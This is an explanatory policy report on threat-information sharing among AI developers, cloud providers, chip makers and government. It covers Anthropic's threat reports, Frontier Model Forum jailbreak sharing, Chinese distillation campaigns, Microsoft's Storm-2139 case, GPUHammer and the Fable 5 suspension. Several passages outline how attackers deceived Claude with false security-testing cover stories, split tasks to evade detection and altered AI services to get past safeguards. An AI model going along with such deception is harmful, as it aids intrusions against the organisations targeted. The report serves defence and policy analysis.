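Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suspected that the Chinese state hackers wanted headlines, because she found it odd that they would use a closely watched American model when they could build their own. If so, the public report gave them publicity that a private warning would not have. But the hackers hid their traffic and lied to the model about their purpose, which suggests that they did not want to be caught.

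### What defenders could have searched for

Beaumont's two complaints are in tension, because if existing tools catch these techniques, a list of indicators would do little to help a company block them. The list would be more useful for finding past intrusions. A company could search its September logs for the group's addresses and, if it found one, look for access that the hackers had left behind. This is the best argument for publishing the list, because Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude and may have missed a victim.

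The list might have been short even for that purpose. The hackers sent their traffic through a private network that disguised its origin. Their tools were mostly open-source programs that security testers also use, so searching for a tool's fingerprint would also flag those testers. The addresses of the servers that collected results from the break-ins would have been more useful, for as long as the group kept using them.

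The distinctive traces were in Anthropic's own records. Many accounts were used for fragments of the same job, with similar cover stories. Requests arrived at several per second, and far more data went in than text came out. OpenAI or Google can search their customers' accounts for these patterns, but a chemical manufacturer can't find them by searching its network. Competing developers therefore had the most to gain from these details. Graham testified that Anthropic was still sharing the results of its investigation with them. Passing users' conversations to a government is harder, for legal reasons that a later section covers.

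Prompts and accounts also go out of date. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who worked for a month entirely with stolen API keys, the passwords that let a customer's software use the model. The activity appeared under the names of the keys' legitimate owners, so a list of suspicious accounts would have identified the victims rather than the hacktivist. In another case, a Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until the products no longer recognised it. File fingerprints of such malware are out of date almost as soon as a security firm circulates them.

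Patterns of behaviour should stay useful for longer than addresses or account names. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out by how they organised the model's work rather than by their technical skill. The company adjusted its detection to look for this pattern. Another developer could do the same without knowing any of the addresses or account names, though it would have to work out what the pattern looks like on its own system.

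### Questions from Congress

On 26 November, 13 days after Anthropic published its report, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) invited the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. The three chairmen who signed the letter took their facts about the campaign from the report and an article in *The Wall Street Journal*, and cited no government source. This may mean that CISA, which their committee oversees, had told them little, but they may also have kept what they knew out of a public letter.

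Graham appeared for Anthropic on 17 December. Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks. Graham said the attackers had disguised their traffic, split the work into harmless-looking pieces and falsely claimed to be doing security testing. Representative Josh Brecheen asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security had worked with Anthropic, so that he could thank it. Graham said he was not an expert on the department's components and offered to follow up. When Representative Dale Strong asked how much the department and CISA can see of such incidents, Graham was not familiar with that either.

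Graham's answers do not show that Anthropic had failed to tell the department, since he runs tests on models and Klein's team handled threat intelligence. But the members did not learn at the hearing whether CISA had heard about the campaign before the public did. Representative Troy Carter asked whether industry and government were sharing threat information at a rate Graham was comfortable with, and Graham answered, "It should always happen faster and more." He wanted AI developers to have the kind of channels with government that critical infrastructure sectors already have. Representative Andy Ogles, who chaired the hearing, suggested a working group of outside experts that would report to the committee.

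### The September 2026 report

Anthropic published its next major threat report on 10 September 2026 (Reuters, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026). The report covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from espionage and fraud to attempts to copy Claude. This time Anthropic included indicators for several cases, among them the attackers' internet addresses, the Telegram groups they used and where they sent stolen data. The report also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an AP article carried by WDBO. These snippets are part of what Easterly had asked for. Anyone can read this material on Anthropic's website without an agreement.

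Anthropic also made it easier for defenders to connect its findings with other people's. It considers the Russian espionage group consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a name security firms already use, and cites a July 2026 Microsoft report on how the group delivers malware through hotel wifi. For the campaign it reported in November 2025, Anthropic had given only its own label, GTG-1002, which no other company's records would contain.

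Anthropic's new openness is uneven. In one case, Chinese-speaking hackers targeted about fifty organisations. Anthropic reports that two of the hackers were undergraduates in Hunan and that one was applying for a job in offensive hacking, but it gives no list of indicators for the case. Indicators such as addresses would be more useful to most defenders than these personal details.

Anthropic again gives few details about what it shared privately. It writes that it informed authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but does not name them or give dates. It also contacted victims in a series of thefts that it links to the criminal group ShinyHunters. In one of those thefts, hackers broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Anthropic does not specify whether it warned those customers or left that to the provider.

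Anthropic was also slow to publish the attackers' addresses. The public waited more than eight months for those from any attack it stopped in December 2025. By then the attackers had probably stopped using them, and the list was useful mainly for searching old logs. Companies with an agreement may have received the same addresses while the attackers were still using them.

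## How competing AI developers warn one another

AI developers had promised to warn one another well before Anthropic found hackers using Claude. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In the second commitment, they agreed to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities, attempts to get around safeguards, and trust and safety risks. They also agreed to set up or join a forum on safety standards where members could share information about threats.

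The White House did not define what would count as sharing, set a deadline or arrange for anyone to check. The commitment to "work toward" sharing is also so loose that a company could arguably meet it by holding one meeting on the subject.

### Scores for deeds and for wording

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 signatories. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for the answers in what each company had itself published by 31 December 2024. Two of them scored every company on every question independently. They agreed in about three quarters of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest. Four of the questions concern sharing:

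| What the company's own publications had to show | Companies that passed |
|---|---|
| It belongs to a forum or similar body | 16 of 16 |
| It shares non-public information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| It belongs to a forum that circulates information on risks | 7 of 16 |
| It shares non-public information with government | 2 of 16 |

All 16 companies passed the easiest of the four questions, on belonging to a forum, because they were members of a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the hardest, because they had agreements that let the institute test their models, and both got full marks on sharing. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft passed three questions. Adobe, Apple, Cohere, Inflection, Nvidia and Palantir passed only the easiest.

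These scores reflect what companies made public as much as what they shared. The companies had not promised to publish proof of sharing, so one that privately warned a competitor about a new jailbreak (a way of wording a request so that a model does what its developer trained it to refuse) would get no credit. OpenAI and Anthropic got a point for agreements about access to their models, but those agreements don't prove that either company ever warned the government about a threat. Meta said it had met the commitment by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues gave it no credit for that under sharing because the material was already public.

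In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the written commitments in the safety frameworks that twelve developers have published, which describe how they will handle catastrophic risks. One of the 65 criteria is whether the company firmly commits to sharing particular information with particular recipients. Anthropic and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90 per cent on that criterion, Amazon 75 and Google DeepMind 50. Seven of the twelve scored 25 or less. OpenAI scored 10 because its framework mentions working with government and industry but does not specify what it would tell them.

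OpenAI could get full marks in one study and 10 per cent in the other because it had done things it had not committed to continuing. Firm wording doesn't prove good practice either. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies with less advanced models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to keep them. Companies can also soften their wording later. In its February 2025 framework, xAI, the developer of the Grok models, committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately", but it changed this in the August version to say that it "may" do so.

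### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Six large American developers have a standing arrangement to warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The six signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The forum had already arranged for researchers at rival firms to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic published and OpenAI's threat reports.

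The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories of information that members may share:

- flaws in the models, such as jailbreaks or tampered training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who may be behind them, how they work and any indicators;
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own.

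These categories cover attackers' names, techniques, indicators and test results, but victims do not appear in them.

The published confidentiality rules mostly concern how a recipient may use shared information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all limited to safety and security, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and fixing flaws in the recipient's own systems. If Google learns from a shared test result that a competitor's unreleased model is unusually good at chemistry, it may test its own model for the same ability but may not use that information to plan a product.

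Outsiders cannot check whether members keep to the agreement. A contributor to the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* could not tell how, or whether, the forum would enforce it, because the full text is not public. The same contributor saw an advantage in privacy, because a company's lawyers and press officers may approve sending a worrying result to five competitors when they would never let researchers publish it.

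According to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and details of security flaws. They have also developed guidance and test data for questions that could serve either research or an attack, for instance in biology. The forum reports that the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member firms. It has not published how many warnings members sent, how quickly they sent them, or whether all six contributed information or some only received it.

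The agreement would not have helped the power company in the phishing example. The criminal asked the model only for polite reminders about an invoice, which did not require breaking into it or getting round its safeguards, so his emails hardly fit any of the three categories. Even if the developer had told the other five members, the nine permitted uses do not include warning an outside victim, though the unpublished text may make an exception. The forum deliberately keeps the scope narrow so that members receive only information their safety and security teams can act on.

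The forum also wants to keep sharing between companies separate from legal reporting. It argues in the 2026 brief that companies will tell each other less if a message to a competitor can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. That is probably true, but keeping the two separate would also allow all six members to know of a serious flaw while the government does not. The forum is still exploring how to share information with governments.

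### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

The best-documented case of these companies sharing information involves distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Developers use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models, but it can also be used on a rival's model. In early 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that could solve difficult problems step by step, OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating whether a competitor had distilled OpenAI's models.

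A year later the accusations became public and more specific. On 12 February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was still extracting answers from American models, by increasingly sophisticated means. Google published a report on distillation the same day and said that attempts to copy its models had increased. On 23 February Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of holding over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

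| Company | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic | Grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship | Account records that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, analysis of images | Account records that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
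| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | Account records and network traces; timing that matched its published product plans |

DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for about one per cent of the total. The figures come from Anthropic alone, which has not published the records behind them.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A warning that reached OpenAI or Google a month after such a change would have described the wrong target.

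### Why each company sees only part of a campaign

The average is roughly 670 exchanges per account, which one busy programmer might generate. The individual requests also look innocent. Anthropic's example is an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and explain every step, which thousands of honest customers might send. It became suspicious only when hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times.

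Anthropic can recognise that pattern if all the accounts are its direct customers. But it does not sell to China, so the companies bought access from commercial proxy services, which spread requests across Anthropic's service and several cloud platforms. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

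The distillers also collected answers from several American developers' models. In an advisory of 8 September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic originally accused. They list versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the models copied. When a developer blocks one route, the traffic moves automatically to another, and some resellers remove the details that would identify the customer.

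Suppose a distiller wants 90,000 worked answers to programming problems. It sends 30,000 requests to Claude directly, 30,000 to Claude through a cloud provider and 30,000 to GPT through a reseller. Anthropic has full account details for the first batch and perhaps much less for the second. OpenAI sees only that the reseller is sending more requests. If Anthropic sends OpenAI the internet addresses and the repeated wording from the first batch, OpenAI can search the reseller's traffic for both. The wording is likely to be more useful, because the reseller may have hidden the addresses.

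### What the companies passed on

Anthropic says that it is sharing technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and "relevant authorities". It has not named the recipients or said when it first told them. In some cases, industry partners told Anthropic they had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped it decide whom to accuse. Some of the exchange must therefore have happened before 23 February.

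The channel became known in April 2026. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the forum declined to comment. The information-sharing agreement was already a year old, so the companies already had contacts.

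Legal uncertainty was a bigger obstacle. People familiar with the matter told the paper that sharing remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed. Competition authorities are normally suspicious of rivals who share information about customers, and a list of suspected distillers tells companies which customers to turn away. In June, the forum's director asked Congress for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law, especially on distillation (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The 2015 Act contains an antitrust exemption, which a later section examines.

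Meanwhile, the government had begun sending information to the companies. On 23 April the White House issued a memo accusing China-based firms of industrial-scale distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reported that the administration planned to share what it knew with American AI companies and help them coordinate. In September the agencies published a list of which models each Chinese company had copied and for what purpose.

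The agencies' September list includes GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or someone may have merged two lists. Either way, an engineer who relied on those dates could search the wrong logs.

### Replies from China

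DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered Anthropic's allegations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In September, none of the six accused companies immediately responded to Bloomberg, according to *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026).

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April memo "pure slander" and the September advisory a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry". A foreign ministry spokeswoman attributed China's progress to its own technological strength, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*.

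The Commerce Ministry gave the fullest reply, translated in the National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry calls distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and points out that American developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models. It accuses Washington of a double standard and of using security agencies to protect private companies from competition.

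The charge of a double standard has some support. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. xAI's Grok is among the models that the agencies want to protect. But many Chinese models are published for anyone to use, so distilling them need not involve false accounts. Anthropic forbids access from China, and its complaint is partly about false accounts, which the ministry's point about neutral methods does not address.

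### Security and market share

The American companies have a commercial interest in stopping distillation. US officials have estimated that distillation costs them billions of dollars in profit a year, according to an anonymous source in the Hindustan Times report. Chinese companies give away much of what they build, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to recover the cost of their data centres from paying customers. Anthropic also supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and it uses the distillation campaigns to argue that China's rapid progress does not mean the restrictions have failed.

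The security argument is that a copied model can have the original's abilities without its safeguards, and that if the copier publishes the weights, criminals can use the model unobserved. Meserole adds that hackers working for a foreign state could use those abilities against the United States.

This argument is much stronger for some abilities than for others. A distilled model that can find and exploit software flaws is a serious concern. But the September advisory also lists customer service dialogue and creative writing among the abilities copied, and a better customer service chatbot mainly threatens the companies that sell such chatbots. The three American developers also have not shown how much of China's progress depends on distillation. A rule that limited sharing to information about the copying of dangerous abilities would be easier to defend as a security measure, but it would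 be hard to apply when the same account asks about both dangerous and harmless ones.

Sharing could also hurt customers who have done nothing wrong. The agencies advise developers to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the copier gets worse training data. If Anthropic wrongly identifies a small software firm as a distiller and passes its details to OpenAI and Google, the firm might get slightly worse answers from all three and never learn why. Such mistakes are more likely because honest customers' requests are mixed in with the distillers'. Neither the companies nor the agencies have described a way for a customer to appeal.

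### Developers outside the forum

In June 2026 Meserole still listed the same six members. Non-members include xAI, Nvidia, Apple, IBM, Cohere, G42, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and all the Chinese developers. The forum announced in February 2026 that it would try sharing information with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies, but it has not named any.

xAI is the most awkward absence. The agencies say that DeepSeek and Moonshot distilled Grok along with the forum members' models, so xAI may hold records that would complete the picture. It may receive Anthropic's indicators through a separate arrangement or from the government, but not as a party to the forum's agreement. Its founder has also taken OpenAI to court, and OpenAI might hesitate to show its evidence of copying to a company that has admitted to copying from it.

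The forum's members have little reason to tell Chinese developers how they detect distillation. They have more reason to share jailbreaks, because one that works on Claude may also work on Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is gaining users in the United States. If a forum member finds such a jailbreak, the other five can strengthen their safeguards before it becomes public, but Moonshot would probably learn of it at the same time as criminals.

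## What cloud providers and chip makers see and report

Cloud providers and chip makers have records that AI developers lack, and they share them through their own channels. Microsoft went to court after it found criminals inside its customers' AI accounts. Nvidia publicly advised its customers about a flaw in one of its graphics processors, the type of chip that runs most AI models, almost six months after researchers in Toronto found it.

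### Microsoft and Storm-2139

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a group that sold access to other people's AI accounts. Its members collected login credentials that customers had left publicly exposed and used them to enter the accounts. They then altered the AI services to get around the safeguards and resold the access, with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities and other forbidden material. The main source is Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (Masada, 2025), published on 27 February 2025.

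Microsoft saw more than a cloud provider normally would because it was also selling the AI service. One of the services involved was Azure OpenAI Service, which runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's machines. Microsoft evidently had the group's prompts and images, since it says it kept them out of its court filings to stop them from spreading. It could also compare activity across many accounts, while a customer could at best have noticed unexplained activity on its own.

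But the accounts were in honest customers' names, so they did not reveal who the intruders were. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified "John Does" in a federal court in Virginia. A plaintiff in such a case can ask the judge for permission to demand records from other companies, such as the one that hosts a suspect's website. The court also let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. Masada writes that the filing helped Microsoft learn more about how the group worked, but does not say which details came from the site.

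The publicity brought in more information. After the court unsealed the case in January, members of the group speculated about who the John Does were and began to blame one another. Several suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others, and one email described a service with over 3,500 users. Such tips need checking because the senders had a strong motive to blame someone else. The publicity also harmed the lawyers, as members of the group posted their personal details and photographs online.

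In February Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It withheld the names of two people in Illinois and Florida to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It also said it was preparing referrals to police in the United States and abroad. Microsoft therefore published the four names before it had finished its formal referrals, although it may have spoken to police informally.

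A civil case suited Microsoft because the company did not have to wait for a prosecutor and already had a team ready, its Digital Crimes Unit, whose work it traces back to 2008. Microsoft says that civil cases let it stop harm in progress and force criminals to rebuild at greater expense.

Masada does not mention when Microsoft noticed the intrusions, or when it told the customers whose credentials the group had used. Those customers most urgently needed to know, because they could have replaced the credentials within minutes, though Microsoft may have disabled them itself. He also does not mention any warning to the celebrities or to OpenAI. Microsoft and OpenAI had not yet signed the Frontier Model Forum's agreement.

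### What GPUHammer does to a model

Rowhammer is a weakness in memory chips that researchers have studied since 2014. Repeatedly reading one row of memory cells can disturb the next row and change a stored 0 to a 1, or the reverse. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show this in the memory of a graphics processor, an Nvidia A6000. One user of a shared processor could change another user's data.

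They tested it on five models that sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Changing a single bit cut average accuracy from 71 per cent to 0.08 per cent, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. The best model fell from 80 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

One bit can do this because of how a computer stores a model's weights. Each weight in the test took up 16 bits, five of which held an exponent that set the number's size. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 normally multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and far outweighs the others in the calculation. Of the four bit changes that *GPUHammer* tested on the models, two changed the top exponent bit and ruined all five models, while the other two changed less important bits and barely affected accuracy.

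The attack's limits affect whom to warn. It works only when the attacker and the victim take turns on the same processor and error correction, a setting that repairs single changed bits, is off. Lin and colleagues saw no changed bits on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a chip common in data centres. They tested few processors because each can cost thousands of dollars.

### Seven months from report to code

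Lin and colleagues followed coordinated disclosure and told Nvidia first. The Register's *Nvidia warns its GPUs* (2025) dates Nvidia's public advice to 9 July.

| Date in 2025 | Who learned of the flaw |
|---|---|
| 15 January | Nvidia, which received a draft of the paper and working code |
| Later, on a date the researchers do not give | Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses, among others |
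| 9 July | Customers who read Nvidia's security notices |
| 13 July | Readers of The Register |
| 15 July | Subscribers to an Israeli research-computing mailing list, to which somebody forwarded the article |
| 12 August | Anyone who wanted the code, when the embargo Nvidia had requested ended |

Nvidia published its advice to customers 175 days after it heard about the problem. Customers then had 34 days to act before the code became available, or less if they relied on the press, because TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* (2025) did not appear until 18 July. NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2025) describes itself as a response to customer inquiries, so some customers had apparently asked about the problem before the notice came out.

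The advice was to make sure error correction was on. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists seven product families that the advice covered, though the researchers had succeeded on only one model. An administrator can switch the setting on with one command and a restart. On the A6000, it slows AI work by 3 to 10 per cent and takes up about 6 per cent of the card's 48 gigabytes of memory. A firm that needs 100 such cards might have to buy another ten or so to get the same work done.

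### Why the customer hears last

Researchers usually tell the maker first because only the maker can produce a fix, but here the fix was already on customers' machines, and they could have used it in January. Nvidia still had good reasons to wait. It had to confirm the result and work out which products were at risk, and it has so many customers that telling them all would amount to telling the public, including attackers. Cloud providers are much easier to tell quietly because they have security teams that can keep a secret. They can also change the setting on thousands of machines at once.

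In January, Nvidia could have recommended turning on error correction on any shared processor without mentioning Rowhammer. Some cautious customers would have done so. Most would probably have asked why they should accept a 10 per cent slowdown, and an honest answer would have revealed the attack. The slowdown is therefore part of the reason for the delay, since customers will rarely accept one to protect against a threat that nobody will describe. Nvidia could still have told its largest direct customers about the attack under a confidentiality agreement, as the researchers did with the cloud providers, but there is no public record of whether it did.

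Customers who turned on error correction were protected for a little over a year. In August 2026 the same Toronto group published GPUThor, an attack that defeats error correction on four Nvidia workstation cards, including the A6000. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the attack gives an ordinary user full control of the host computer, which is far more serious than making a model give wrong answers. Nvidia issued a notice on 21 August, and the paper came out four days later. The researchers had warned in 2025 that an attack that changed several bits at once might get past error correction. An administrator who followed the 2025 advice but missed the 2026 notice would still have thought the cards were safe.

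### What Nvidia knows about where its chips are

A chip maker's sales records do not show whether a buyer has resold a processor or moved it to another country. Software can provide this information if the buyer runs it. In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, which customers use to monitor the performance of their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in but did not say whether it would work against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

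Nvidia seems to have given different answers about chip tracking depending on who asked. In March 2026 its trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, called the tracking that Congress was considering "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him in technical discussions that "of course" they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Foster concedes that Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. When the same magazine asked about smuggling in October, Nvidia replied that the known diversion was insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had.

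This position then became hard to keep. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and a large customer of Nvidia, is under criminal investigation in the United States over alleged chip smuggling. It says it complies with export law. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, pressure for stricter controls grew partly because of reports that US officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive, who was close to Nvidia's chief executive, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Beijing rejects the allegation. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States (firms that mainly rent out AI processors) to use Fleet Intelligence so that the US government can audit where the chips are.

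### What the Chip Security Act would make companies report

The bill that Foster co-sponsors would turn part of this knowledge into a legal duty. Under the text introduced in May 2025, the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), the Commerce Department would have 180 days from enactment to impose a reporting rule on anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export the chips it covers. The exporter would have to "promptly report to the Under Secretary of Industry and Security", the official in charge of export controls, on obtaining credible information that a chip:

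- is somewhere other than the location given in the application;
- has gone to a different user from the one named there;
- has suffered tampering or an attempt at it, including attempts to disable or fool the location check.

The US Congress's published text of the Senate companion bill has the same clause. The clause doesn't specify how many days "promptly" means. It also covers only information that the exporter obtains, so a company that never checks on its chips would have little to report.

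The bill's other main requirement, a security mechanism for exported chips, deals with that problem. The mechanism could be an inspection of the site, a declaration by the company or a signal from the chip. With a signal, the chip answers a message from a server in a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A reply within 10 milliseconds means that it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The signal is the hardest option to cheat, and Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, found it to be the cheapest as well.

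Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, makes a sensible objection in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* to the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It allows "periodic" inspections, and an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. That version also gives Commerce up to a year to require the mechanism, longer than the original bill did. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises the opposite worry, that the mechanism could do too much. American government and military systems use the same chips, and an attacker who broke the mechanism might locate or even disable them. The risk depends heavily on the design. In-person inspection, for example, adds no new way into a chip.

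As of 4 December 2026, the Act was close to passing but was not yet law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it. On 3 December, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to put it in the final version, according to the reporter Maggie Eastland. Her sources said the negotiators had made minimal changes, which suggests that the reporting duty may have survived. But the final text had not been released, and neither chamber had voted on it.

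Even if the duty passes unchanged, it will not help with most of the threats described so far. The reports would go to export control officials, and the clause does not mention AI developers or CISA. A flaw like GPUHammer would not trigger a report, because it does not involve moving the chip or tampering with its location check.

### Detecting the theft of a model

A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each fills two terabytes, and copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. A thief copying at a hundredth of that speed would need 18 days but would be much harder to notice among ordinary traffic. The developer has its own logs, but an intruder who controls its accounts may be able to alter them. A separate record kept by the cloud provider would then be better evidence.

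| What would help the developer | Who has it | What commonly keeps it from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| An independent record of data leaving the machines that store the weights | Cloud provider | The contract may not provide for it, or the provider may delete it early |
| Logins by the provider's own staff, and changes to the software beneath the developer's | Cloud provider | The provider treats its internal security as confidential |
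| A new customer that suddenly runs a very large model | Another cloud provider | Its duty of confidentiality to that customer |
| Flaws that let one user of a processor reach another's data | Chip maker | An embargo |
| A large group of processors in an unexpected place | Chip maker | Confidentiality towards the buyer |

The large developers' contracts with their cloud providers are mostly secret, so outsiders cannot tell which of these records a given developer receives. Cloud contracts commonly make the provider responsible for the buildings and hardware, and the customer responsible for its own accounts and data. A provider that notices odd traffic from a customer's machines may therefore reasonably treat it as the customer's own business. A developer can ask for a clause that requires the provider to keep traffic records for, say, 90 days and to call a named person about an unusual transfer,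 but it has to ask before a theft, while it still has bargaining power.

Commercial rivalry makes cloud providers and AI developers cautious with each other. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent machines to developers and also build their own models, so a developer may not want its provider to watch its work too closely. Encryption that hides a model's weights from the provider's staff protects against theft by those staff. Nvidia's version, which reserves whole processors for one customer, would also have blocked the GPUHammer attack. But encryption leaves the provider with only the volume and destination of traffic to judge by, so a developer that uses it has to do more of the monitoring itself.

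## The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On Thursday 11 June 2026, Amazon told the US Treasury Secretary about a weakness in Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had released two days earlier. By 10 p.m. the next day, Anthropic had switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and is available only to selected organisations that use it to defend software. Amazon was an unlikely informant because it sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business and has invested at least $13 billion in the company.

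In the earlier cases, companies mostly decided what to tell the government. This time, officials had information about a company's product and acted on it. Anthropic says they did so before showing the company anything in writing.

### The channels in place before June

Anthropic and the government were already in close contact. In April Anthropic had judged an earlier Mythos model too good at finding software flaws for general release. It gave the model to selected companies so they could fix their own software before attackers found the flaws. This programme, Project Glasswing, began with 12 American technology and financial firms, including Amazon and Microsoft. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic added about 40 US software companies in consultation with security agencies. Anthropic then gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many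 of them abroad, and the administration approved it.

Glasswing therefore let officials see who would get the model and raise objections. That arrangement came under strain when Anthropic told officials it had added about 50 organisations to the approved list. They suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Some reports named SK Telecom, which denied any link to China. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the suspension, apparently over the same firm.

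The government also had technical testers. CAISI had worked with Anthropic on testing before release for nearly two years, and on 5 May it made voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, describes such agreements as covering national security risks, especially in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. CAISI also chairs a taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), formed in November 2024. Its founding members include the NSA, CISA, the Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health, and by May 2026 more than ten agencies took part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. TRAINS members assess national security risks together, so the taskforce was an obvious group to ask how dangerous a weakness in a model's safeguards was.

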